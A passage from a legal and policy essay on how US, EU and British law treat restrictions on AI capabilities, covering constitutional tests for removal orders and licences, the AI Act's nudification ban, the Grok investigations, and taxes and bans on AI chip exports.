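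The judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. This may be the better argument, because it doesn't require a machine or its maker to be the speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Returning a card takes only a minute, but the Court found that the requirement burdened the rights of Americans who wanted to read their mail. It did not rely on the foreign authors' rights.

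If people have a similar right to read what a chatbot writes, removing a capability and making it harder to use could both violate that right. A company could still choose to put up a paywall without raising a constitutional problem, but a state law requiring users to register before asking about communism would probably be unconstitutional.

### A removal order, a licence and a penalty

Suppose Congress is considering three laws about nerve agents. A *removal order* would require every developer to make its models unable to explain how to produce these agents. A *licence law* would forbid releasing a powerful model until a government agency had tested and approved it. A *penalty law* would impose 20 years in prison for using a model to help make a nerve agent.

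| Law | If judges see a restriction on protected speech | If judges see a rule about conduct or a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Removal order | Strict scrutiny, because it targets a topic | Intermediate scrutiny or less |
| Licence law | Prior restraint, which needs strict limits and quick review by a court | Ordinary licensing, as for a drug or an aircraft |
| Penalty law | Hard to defend if it punishes mere questions | Easy to defend if it punishes helping to make the weapon |

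The penalty law is the safest constitutionally. Making a chemical weapon is a crime, and the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that is part of committing a crime. The law would become vulnerable to challenge if Congress extended it to anyone who asks a model how nerve agents work, because that would include students, novelists and people worried about a nearby chemical plant.

Penalties on developers need more care. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a law that punished him for having an obscene book in his shop whether or not he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would protect themselves by stocking only books they had read, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. AI developers can't read their models' answers in advance either. If a state fined them for every unlawful answer, however careful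 they had been, they would have a reason to block whole subjects. The same problem arises when a company removes a photo editor to avoid paying damages, but here the penalty may be unconstitutional as well as wasteful.

The removal order would be harder to defend. The government would argue that the order regulates a dangerous function, like a rule against selling rifles that convert easily to automatic fire. Chemists would argue that it suppresses answers because of their subject. If the chemists won that argument, the government would have to prove that less restrictive measures, such as logging requests or giving vetted researchers supervised access to a full model, would not work.

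In *Playboy*, the government lost partly because it had little hard evidence of how often children saw anything. For nerve agents, it would need evidence that models give attackers real help and that penalties would fail to deter some attackers. It would have a decent chance, because the one law the Court has upheld under strict scrutiny in a free-speech case also concerned terrorism, and the judges relied heavily on the executive's assessment of the danger.

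A law requiring developers to remove a capability might be constitutional when Congress passes it but not after technology improves. In 2004 the Supreme Court left a law against online pornography blocked because filters on home computers might protect children just as well while restricting adults less, but it recognised that the technology was changing quickly. If developers learn to remove nerve-agent chemistry without removing pesticide chemistry, a law that requires them to remove both will be hard to call the least restrictive means.

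Supervised access is a burden because a chemist has to prove who they are before reading something they have a right to read. If the speech is fully protected, supervised access would face the same test as complete removal under the footnote in *Paxton*. But it would be more likely to pass, because the chemist could still get the answer. So the difference between removing a capability and making it harder to use can strongly affect the outcome of a case, even when the test is the same.

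The licence law looks most like the old censorship of printing presses. Judges have allowed some licences for speech, such as those that American states once required for films, but only if the censor decides quickly, carries the burden of proof and goes promptly to court. A law that let an agency delay an application for a year, or refuse it because the model seemed "unsafe" in some undefined way, would fail this test. If judges treated releasing a model like selling a machine, the Constitution would not require these safeguards, though ordinary administrative law would still apply.

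In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. The order shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the feared harm is great enough. But like withholding a model, the restraint was useful only while nobody else published the same thing.

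### Tools with lawful and unlawful uses

Governments can also leave a tool on sale and hold its supplier responsible for what customers do with it. American judges have worked out the limits of this approach mostly in copyright cases, which they decided under statutes and older case law, not the First Amendment.

In the 1970s, film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. People could use it lawfully, to record a programme and watch it later, or unlawfully, to copy films and sell them. The appeals court held Sony liable because it thought infringement was the machine's main or most conspicuous use. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that selling the recorder was lawful because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

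This rule is much more permissive than the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because a court looks for a substantial lawful use and doesn't ask whether the harm outweighs that use.

The Court tightened the rule in 2005 for suppliers who encourage misuse. Grokster and another company gave away file-sharing software that had some lawful uses, but they promoted it as a way to get copyrighted music for free. The Court held that they could be liable for inducing their users to infringe.

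In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court settled what happens when a supplier knows about misuse but doesn't encourage it. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

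On 25 March 2026, all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement, or that it tailored the service to infringement and the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

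Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard under which someone who knew about infringement and materially contributed to it could be liable. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. Under the majority's reasoning, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. Sotomayor would have kept liability for anyone who deliberately helps a wrongdoer, and compared such help to handing a gun to someone certain to shoot another person with it.

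The facts help explain why the majority was reluctant. A household, a coffee shop or a student residence may share one connection, and Cox couldn't tell which person had copied the music. If each notice had exposed it to large damages, the cheapest response would often have been to disconnect everyone who shared the connection. Sotomayor is right that the decision leaves providers with little reason to act even in obvious cases. But a rule based on knowledge alone would have led to many innocent people losing their internet access.

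The law firm Knobbe Martens expects the decision to matter for generative AI services too (*The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, 2026). The decision helps developers of open-weight models most because, like Sony with the Betamax, they release a tool with many lawful uses and can't control what people do with it afterwards. The same reasoning would not protect someone who built and advertised an app for undressing strangers, because they both tailored the app to the harm and encouraged the harm.

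A company that hosts its own model is in a weaker position than Cox. It sees each request, can refuse it, and produces the picture on its own machines, so a court might hold the company responsible for making the picture, not just for supplying a tool. Copyright law also has a separate rule for companies that profit directly from infringement they could have supervised, which *Cox* did not change. Because the decision interprets federal copyright law, it doesn't stop states from applying their own law to developers whose products injure people, or Congress from making knowledge enough for liability.

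### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators are not waiting for judges to decide how far the First Amendment protects AI. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a *right-to-compute* law. Under it, government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

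This is very close to strict scrutiny, but it applies even when no speech is involved. To invoke it, a chemist in Montana who ran an open-weight model at home would have to show only that a state rule restricted a lawful use of the computer, not that the model's weights or answers are speech.

Montana's law has no separate, milder test for burdens. A state order to remove pesticide chemistry from models would clearly restrict lawful computing. Requiring a licence to own powerful chips would too, and a very high tax on them arguably would. A prison sentence for releasing nerve gas would not, because the law protects computing only for lawful purposes. The state can therefore punish misuse more easily than it can prevent it by removing what lawful users need.

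The legislature left room for some restrictions by listing examples of compelling interests, including stopping fraud and protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. The law also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls. Chemical weapons are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and few judges would doubt that preventing mass murder is compelling. They would instead have to decide whether the state could have prevented it while restricting fewer lawful uses.

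In 2025 legislators in Ohio introduced a similar bill, and legislators in New Hampshire proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. A constitutional right would be a stronger protection than a statute like Montana's, which a later legislature can repeal or override. Neither kind of state law can stop Congress, so a valid federal order to remove a capability would still apply in Montana.

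## European and British law: bans, filters and fines

European judges usually ask whether a law limits a fundamental right and, if so, whether the limit is justified, whereas American judges first ask what kind of speech the law restricts. For European Union (EU) law, the test is in Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. The rights most at stake with AI are the freedom to express and receive information (Article 11) and the freedom to run a business (Article 16).

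The Charter, like the First Amendment, mainly restrains public bodies, so the EU would have to justify a law requiring a block like X's.

### The essence of a right

Under Article 52(1), a law may limit a right only if it respects the "essence" of that right and passes a test of *proportionality*. To pass, the limit must serve a recognised public aim or protect other people's rights, be suited to that purpose, and go no further than necessary. The harm it does must also not be excessive compared with the benefit.

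If a law destroys the essence of a right, it is invalid however much good it does. Judges weigh harms and benefits only when a law limits the right without destroying its essence. This looks like a legal version of the distinction between removing an option entirely and making it unattractive by burdening it.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not drawn the line there. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it considered a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. It found the essence of privacy intact because the companies did not keep the content, but it struck down the directive as disproportionate. A year later, in *Schrems*, a case about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States, the Court held that giving public authorities general access to the content of people's communications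 violated the essence of privacy. It also held that leaving people no legal way to see or correct their data violated the essence of the right to go to court. The Court has rarely made such findings since.

Even a complete ban can leave the essence of a right intact. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned all broadcasting of the Russian state channel RT France within its territory. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July, partly because it was temporary and reversible and the channel's staff could still do research and interviews.

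The essence test depends on how much of a right survives, whereas Steiner would count every closed option as a loss of freedom. An order to remove nerve-agent chemistry from all AI models would leave people free to read, write and argue about almost everything else, so judges would almost certainly go on to ask whether it was proportionate, as they would for a tax. A heavy enough burden can also threaten the essence of a right. If a government charged newspapers €1 million for every political article, they could still publish, but it is hard to believe that the essence of free expression would survive.

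### A block that only has to discourage

The Court of Justice considered imperfect website blocking in *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014). Two film producers wanted the Austrian internet provider UPC Telekabel to block its customers' access to kino.to, a website that offered their films without permission. An Austrian court ordered UPC to block the site but let it choose the method. UPC could avoid a penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures. UPC objected that it had no business relationship with the site's operators and that users could easily get around any block.

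The Court accepted that perhaps no technique would end the infringement completely. The block only had to prevent access or, at least, make it difficult and seriously discourage UPC's customers from trying. In the terms used for AI safeguards, EU law allowed a court to order an attempted removal that would only make access harder for determined users.

The Court found that the order left the essence of UPC's freedom to run a business intact because UPC could choose a method that suited its resources. But it also required that UPC target the block strictly, so that customers could still reach lawful information, and that customers be able to challenge the block in court.

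The company has to guess how much blocking is acceptable before a judge reviews what it did. If it blocks too little, the film producers can ask for a penalty, but blocking too much interferes with its customers' right to information. A developer under a general duty to prevent misuse of its model would have the same problem.

### Upload filters

*Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) was about filters that check uploads before other users can see them. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms such as YouTube liable when users upload protected works, unless they have made their best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that the owners have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts of the directive that require platforms to prevent uploads. It argued that no large platform could comply without automatic filters, which would also block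 lawful material.

The Court agreed that platforms with a great many uploads would need automatic filters and that this restricted free expression. It still upheld the directive, because of the protection it gives to lawful uploads:

- Platforms only have to make their best efforts to keep out unlawful material, but they must not in fact block lawful material, such as a parody or a quotation in a review.
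- A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate the freedom of expression.
- Platforms don't have to block material if they would need to make their own assessment of whether it is lawful.
- Users must be able to complain to the platform, have a person review the decision and go to court.

Poland had suggested that platforms should have to remove works only after the owners complained. The Court agreed that this would restrict users less, but thought it would protect copyright less well.

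The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose decisions also matter in Britain, reached a similar conclusion about overblocking in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A Turkish court wanted to block one website that it said insulted the memory of Atatürk. The authorities blocked all of Google Sites, including the academic pages of a doctoral student unconnected to the case. The European Court found that this violated the student's freedom of expression. It held that blocking in advance could be lawful, but only under a strict legal framework with effective review by judges.

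### Consequences for filters on AI models

If the EU ordered developers to stop their models from helping anyone make nerve agents, *Telekabel* suggests that the safeguards would not have to be unbreakable. A filter that took experts several hours to get past would seriously discourage most people, although the EU might reasonably demand more when a single success could kill thousands.

Lawful requests to a chatbot would be harder to protect than lawful uploads. Copyright filters mostly compare an upload with files that the owners have supplied, but a chatbot filter has to classify requests that may be new, often without information about their purpose. If judges applied the Polish ruling strictly, a law could not require developers to block requests whose purpose they would have to guess.

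Judges might not apply it so strictly. The Court relied partly on the wording of the copyright directive, which expressly protects lawful uploads, and the harm in that case was lost income. Judges could accept more mistakes in a filter meant to prevent mass murder, especially because a chemist who gets no answer from a chatbot can still consult a textbook. But developers would probably need to offer a way to appeal, such as a human review of the refusal or supervised access to a fuller model.

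Removing material from the training data raises a different problem, because the model can't produce chemistry it never learned, even if a user's complaint succeeds. But it avoids monitoring users, which carries some weight in EU law. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made a Belgian internet provider scan all its customers' traffic for pirated works, at its own expense and for an unlimited time.

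### Practices, models and fines in the AI Act

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, bans certain practices outright (Article 5) and sets conditions for others. Many *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants, may be sold only if they meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Developers of the most powerful general models have further duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the original eight and postponed the high-risk rules. The other fines in the table are those set in 2024:

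| Part of the AI Act | Maximum fine for a company | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of yearly worldwide turnover | Since 2 February 2025; the two new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| General models with systemic risk (Article 55) | €15 million or 3% | Since 2 August 2025 |
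| Misleading the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | Since 2 August 2025 |

The limit is whichever amount is higher, or the lower one for small companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned practice. Article 99 sets most of these fines, but a separate article covers general models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the act on 2 August 2026.

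Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act restrict what people do with a system or what they sell it for. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but a games company could use the same software on its players, subject to other rules. The act also bans some kinds of social scoring and some ways of predicting crime from a person's profile, but it doesn't require developers to make models incapable of either.

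The AI Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act. Nor does it cover systems built solely for scientific research, or research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a laboratory can build a system that it would not be allowed to sell.

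Article 55 comes closer to regulating capabilities. It covers general models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer has to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The act doesn't list abilities that the model must lack. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 suggests filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and releasing it in stages. A developer can therefore remove an ability or make it harder to reach, as long as this reduces the risk enough. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model as a last resort.

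### The new ban on nudification tools

The two new bans respond to *nudification* tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. One ban covers realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, a supporter who helped steer the law through Parliament, called the change an "outright ban" on nudification apps. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, another supporter who worked on the law as a member of Parliament, wanted to target the technology rather than only reprimand platforms.

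The European Union explains in the preamble that its ban should not stop developers from building the technical capability to generate or alter images. The ban prohibits a supplier from putting a system on the market if the system is intended to make the forbidden material. It also applies if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical modification and the supplier lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

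So a general image generator with good filters stays legal even if it has learned everything it would need to undress someone in an image. The preamble lists filtering, usage restrictions, refusal training and cleaning the training data as possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This resembles *Telekabel*, since a supplier may comply without making such images impossible to generate. But a supplier will struggle to defend a filter that performs much worse than competitors' filters, as Grok's did in Reuters' tests.

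Open-weight models are not exempt. If users can switch off a model's filter by deleting a few lines of code, a regulator could decide that this is not a significant technical modification and give the filter little weight. If users would have to retrain the model at some expense, the developer has a better defence. The preamble also says that what is reasonable depends on how the developer distributes the system, so a regulator can't expect a developer to repair copies that people already run at home. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to clean the training data before release than developers of hosted models, who can improve their filters later.

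The ban is narrower than the block X announced in January 2026. It does not cover bikini pictures or other partly nude pictures of adults that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. It also allows consensual material, but suppliers of tools made for intimate pictures must provide a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

The legislators concluded that the restriction is proportionate and respects the essence of the freedoms of expression and business, as the Charter requires. They cited its limits, such as the exception for consent and the rule that safeguards need only be "reasonable and adequate". Judges could still disagree, but the law is narrow enough to have a good chance of being upheld.

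A private individual who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image is largely outside the ban, because the ban on use applies to *deployers*, which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. National criminal law has to cover these cases. A 2024 directive requires EU countries to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes without the consent of the person shown, if this is likely to cause serious harm, but gives them until June 2027. The AI Act therefore targets the tool and its supplier, and the directive only requires countries to punish the user.

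### The first days of the ban

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still online, according to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The tenth site, which was governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone.

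The researchers had tested the ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that none rejected it, eight began undressing the person without payment, and five delivered a nude picture for free. Nine sites mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box for the user to tick. The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

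One afternoon is too short a time to judge the ban fairly. A €35 million fine deters a site that makes €5 million a year only if the chance of having to pay is above one in seven, and many operators are hard to identify or outside the EU. The Austrian Green politician Lena Schilling told reporters that a ban nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras. Krone reports that three member states, including Austria, had not yet set up the authority meant to enforce the act.

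Governments can also pressure the companies these sites depend on. Eight of the ten let users log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps spreading through their services. If app stores and card companies cut the sites off, the tools will still exist, but casual users will have more trouble finding and paying for them.

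### The European investigation of X

The new ban came too late to cover the Grok pictures of January 2026, so the EU's main case against X is under an older law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In January the Commission began investigating whether X had done this before adding Grok's functions to its platform, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission had already fined X €120 million under the same law for other failings, including its misleading blue check marks.

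The investigation was still open in early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a system related to that service. Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needs new rules or just better enforcement of those it has.

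Better enforcement of the old law might have been enough for X. If X had studied the image editor before launching it and acted on what it found, it could have prevented much of the harm. But the old law's duty to assess such risks applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The specialised undressing sites are far smaller, so a ban that covers suppliers of any size fills a gap.

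### The British investigation and new offences

Britain has left the EU, so neither the Charter nor the AI Act applies to what its government does. British judges instead apply the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires restrictions on free expression to be proportionate but has no general clause protecting the essence of rights.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep people from seeing it and remove it quickly once they know about it. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that Ofcom judges whether a platform's precautions are good enough and does not tell the platform which posts to delete. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the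 most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it.

The law first imposes costs on the supplier and can then try to make the service unavailable to everyone in the country. The court may order this last step only if it is proportionate and needed to prevent significant harm. Blocking all of X would also cut off millions of lawful posts, much as the Turkish order cut off a student's research.

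In October 2026, Ofcom announced that it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If it thought X had, it would publish a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision, so no fine was imminent.

The investigation had already led xAI to stop British users of the separate Grok chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornography, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). This restriction covers far more than fake nudes of real people, including pornography that adults in Britain may lawfully view.

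The Online Safety Act gives companies a reason to remove more than the law requires. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside the act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A company whose chatbot can generate pornography has to check its users' ages, whereas a simple chatbot that can't may fall outside the act altogether. Parliament left adults free to see the material, but some companies will find it cheaper to remove it for everyone.

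When the scandal broke, it was unclear how the act applied to pictures made by a platform's own software, as City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* points out. Parliament had written it mainly for material that users post. But once someone shares an AI picture on X, the act treats it like any other post.

British criminal law also applies to the people who make the images. A 2025 law made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and the government brought this into force in early 2026, after the Grok episode. Making a realistic fake image of child abuse was already a crime. These offences cover private individuals at home, who are exempt from the EU's ban on use.

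In February 2025 the government also proposed up to five years in prison for possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to make child abuse images, and in January 2026 it said it would ban the supply of nudification tools. A possession offence goes further than the AI Act because it covers someone who has such a model on a home computer but has not yet used it. The offence still relies on the threat of punishment, however, and the police can't easily find a file that its owner never shares.

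The measures that followed the Grok episode, or applied to it, were aimed at different targets:

| Measure | Main target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU investigation under the Digital Services Act | Supplier (X) | Open, with no decision |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Tool and supplier, and professional users | In force since 2 December; draft guidelines open for comment until 8 January 2027 |
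| EU directive on sexual deepfakes | User | Member states have until June 2027 to apply it |
| Ofcom investigation | Supplier (X) | Evidence gathered by October; no provisional view announced in that update |
| British offence of creating or requesting fake intimate images | User | In force |

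## Trade law: banning or taxing AI chip exports

These European and British measures target finished AI products and the people who sell or use them. Governments can also act earlier, by controlling who gets the chips needed to train and run large models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. If the United States wants fewer of them to reach China, it can ban the exports or tax them. World trade rules generally allow export taxes and forbid export bans, while the US Constitution allows the bans and forbids the taxes.

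### Why world trade rules prefer taxes

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the World Trade Organization's (WTO) main treaty on trade in goods. Its Article XI forbids "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on imports and exports (reprinted in Jean Monnet Program, 2006). Quotas and restrictive licences therefore break the rule, but taxes don't.

The usual reason for preferring a tax to a limit on quantity is that a tax interferes less with trade and is easier to negotiate away. Suppose a country taxes exports of a chip at 25%. Buyers willing to pay enough can still get it, and everyone can see what the government charges. If the country instead allows only 10,000 chips to be exported each year, buyers who come after the limit is reached get none at any price, and the officials who grant the licences can favour their friends. Trading partners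 can also negotiate a tax down from 25% to 20% and later to 10%.

Article XI has its own exceptions, but none of those listed in Occidental College's *General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions* covers a ban on selling chips to China. They are temporary export limits to relieve a critical shortage of food or other essentials, rules on classification and grading, and certain limits on farm and fishery imports.

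The exception that might fit is Article XXI, which lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken during a war or other international emergency. The United States maintains that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels can check whether there really is an emergency. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States answered that national security was not a matter for the WTO to decide.

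It can also be hard to tell a charge from a restriction. In the 1980s Japan's trade ministry pressed its chipmakers not to export below cost. The ministry set no quota and passed no law, and foreign buyers could have as many chips as they would pay for. A GATT panel still found in 1988 that Japan had broken Article XI. A minimum price makes a product more expensive, as a tax does, but the permission for taxes didn't cover it because it isn't a tax.

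### Why the US Constitution prefers bans

The Export Clause of the Constitution reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Heritage Foundation's *The Export Taxation Clause* explains that delegates from the southern farming states feared such a tax would fall mainly on them, because their economies depended on exports much more than the North's did. It adds that George Mason of Virginia warned that the more numerous northern states could use the tax to overwhelm the southern economies.

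Congress may still ban exports under its power over foreign trade. It banned nearly all of them in the Embargo Act of 1807, and a federal judge upheld the act the following year.

The clause makes sense as protection against a northern majority tempted to tax exports, even though a planter would much rather pay a 5% tax than lose every foreign customer to a ban. An export tax would have let that majority spend money that came mostly from the South. A ban would have brought in no money and hurt the northern merchants whose ships carried the crops, so the majority would have had little reason to vote for one.

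The two rules rank bans and taxes in opposite order because they were written to prevent different abuses. Trade negotiators wanted to keep goods moving and make governments' restrictions visible, while the southern delegates wanted to stop a majority from funding itself by taxing a minority's exports. Neither rule rests on a general view about whether losing an option is worse than paying for it. American free-speech law differs from both because it usually applies the same test to burdens and bans.

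American judges read the Export Clause strictly. According to Justia's *Duties on Exports From States*, a general tax on all property is lawful even if some of the property is later exported, but the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax as applied to exports. The government had called the tax a fee for using the ports. The Court rejected this because the tax was a percentage of the cargo's value, which has little to do with how much a ship uses a port.

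### A share of Nvidia's sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. That August, President Trump agreed to license sales of the H20 and of the MI308, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, if the companies gave the government 15% of the revenue. The White House said it was still working out whether this was legal, Tom's Hardware reported. Capital Brief's *Nvidia warns Trump's demand for 15% H20 revenue cut risks litigation* adds that officials had told Nvidia they expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

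In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to the H200, a much more powerful chip, and raised the share to 25%. The policy's final legal form, set in January 2026, combines two documents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, changed its policy on chips like the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had normally refused licences to send these chips to China, but now considers each application on its merits. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before export. A company may send China at most half as many of these chips as it sells for use in the United States. Applications to send the chips to China directly from another country still face a presumption of refusal.

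The other is a presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). It puts a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, but exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, public bodies and several other uses.

A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and the US government collects its 25% when the chip enters.

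The arrangement has brought in little so far. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped the first H200s in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, and that they made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. A 25% share of that would be at most about $220 million. In November, Nvidia still assumed no such revenue from China in its forecast, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

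### Was it an unlawful export tax?

In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that both charges are illegal for three reasons. First, the export control statute forbids BIS from charging any fee in connection with a licence application. Second, only Congress can impose taxes, and a payment that raises general revenue instead of covering the cost of a service is a tax. Third, the Export Clause prohibits charges based on the value of exports.

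The government has possible defenses of the 15% charge. H20 chips can travel from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, so they may not count as articles "exported from any State", though the Supreme Court has never settled this. Another defense, which the trade lawyer Clark Packard described to Reason (2025), is that the clause limits Congress, while here the president was acting alone. But that defense raises Dong's second reason, that a president has no power to tax unless Congress grants it.

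The administration could also say that the companies agreed to pay. The Tax Policy Center notes that the administration seemed inclined to present the government as a sort of business partner. But Nvidia could refuse to pay only by giving up the sales, and most taxes work the same way.

The 25% charge has a firmer legal basis on paper. A 1962 law lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The proclamation says that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and that the tariff will encourage production at home.

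This explanation fits the tariff badly. The exemptions cover almost every use of the chips inside the country, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China. Those chips enter the country only because BIS requires it, and a chip that stays only long enough for a test does not make Americans more dependent on foreign supply. Dong cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on marine insurance, as applied to export shipments, because insuring the voyage was an integral part of exporting. The same seems true of a compulsory stop at an American laboratory.

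The proclamation also denies *drawback*, the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods. If importers could claim it here, the government would keep almost none of the tariff on re-exported goods. But American tariffs on steel have also denied drawback, so this clause is weaker evidence than it might seem.

Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two main tax committees, called the arrangement an apparently unconstitutional export tax in a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on 12 November. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* quotes another Democrat, Gregory Meeks, who says Nvidia's top lawyer at first objected to the charge on the H20. These accusations come from political opponents. Nobody had sued when Dong wrote in January 2026, and no court seems to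 have ruled on either export charge since.

Unsurprisingly, Nvidia hasn't gone to court. The charge takes only part of what Nvidia would make from a sale, while a ban would cost it the full amount, and a lawsuit that removed the charge might also remove the licence. Dong thinks others could sue, including rival chipmakers, American AI companies whose Chinese competitors get the chips, and states such as California that would collect less tax from Nvidia.

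Nvidia's position suggests a more general defence of the charge. If the government can forbid a sale completely, it is hard to see whom it wrongs by allowing the sale for a fee. But a government that can sell exceptions has a reason to forbid more than security requires. The southern delegates worried about the same temptation in the case of planters. Fortune (2025) reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already presenting the 15% deal as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell.

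The charge does little for security either. If H200s are dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make them safer. The 25% is also hard to defend as a price in Cooter's sense, which makes buyers take account of the harm. Such a price should depend on the harm, but a military laboratory and an online shop would pay the same rate.

The two bodies of law treat the various measures like this:

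| Measure | World trade rules | US Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip exports to China | Breaks Article XI unless the security exception applies | Allowed |
| Limit on the number of chips sent to China | Breaks Article XI unless the security exception applies | Allowed |
| Tax on chip exports to every country | Allowed | Forbidden |
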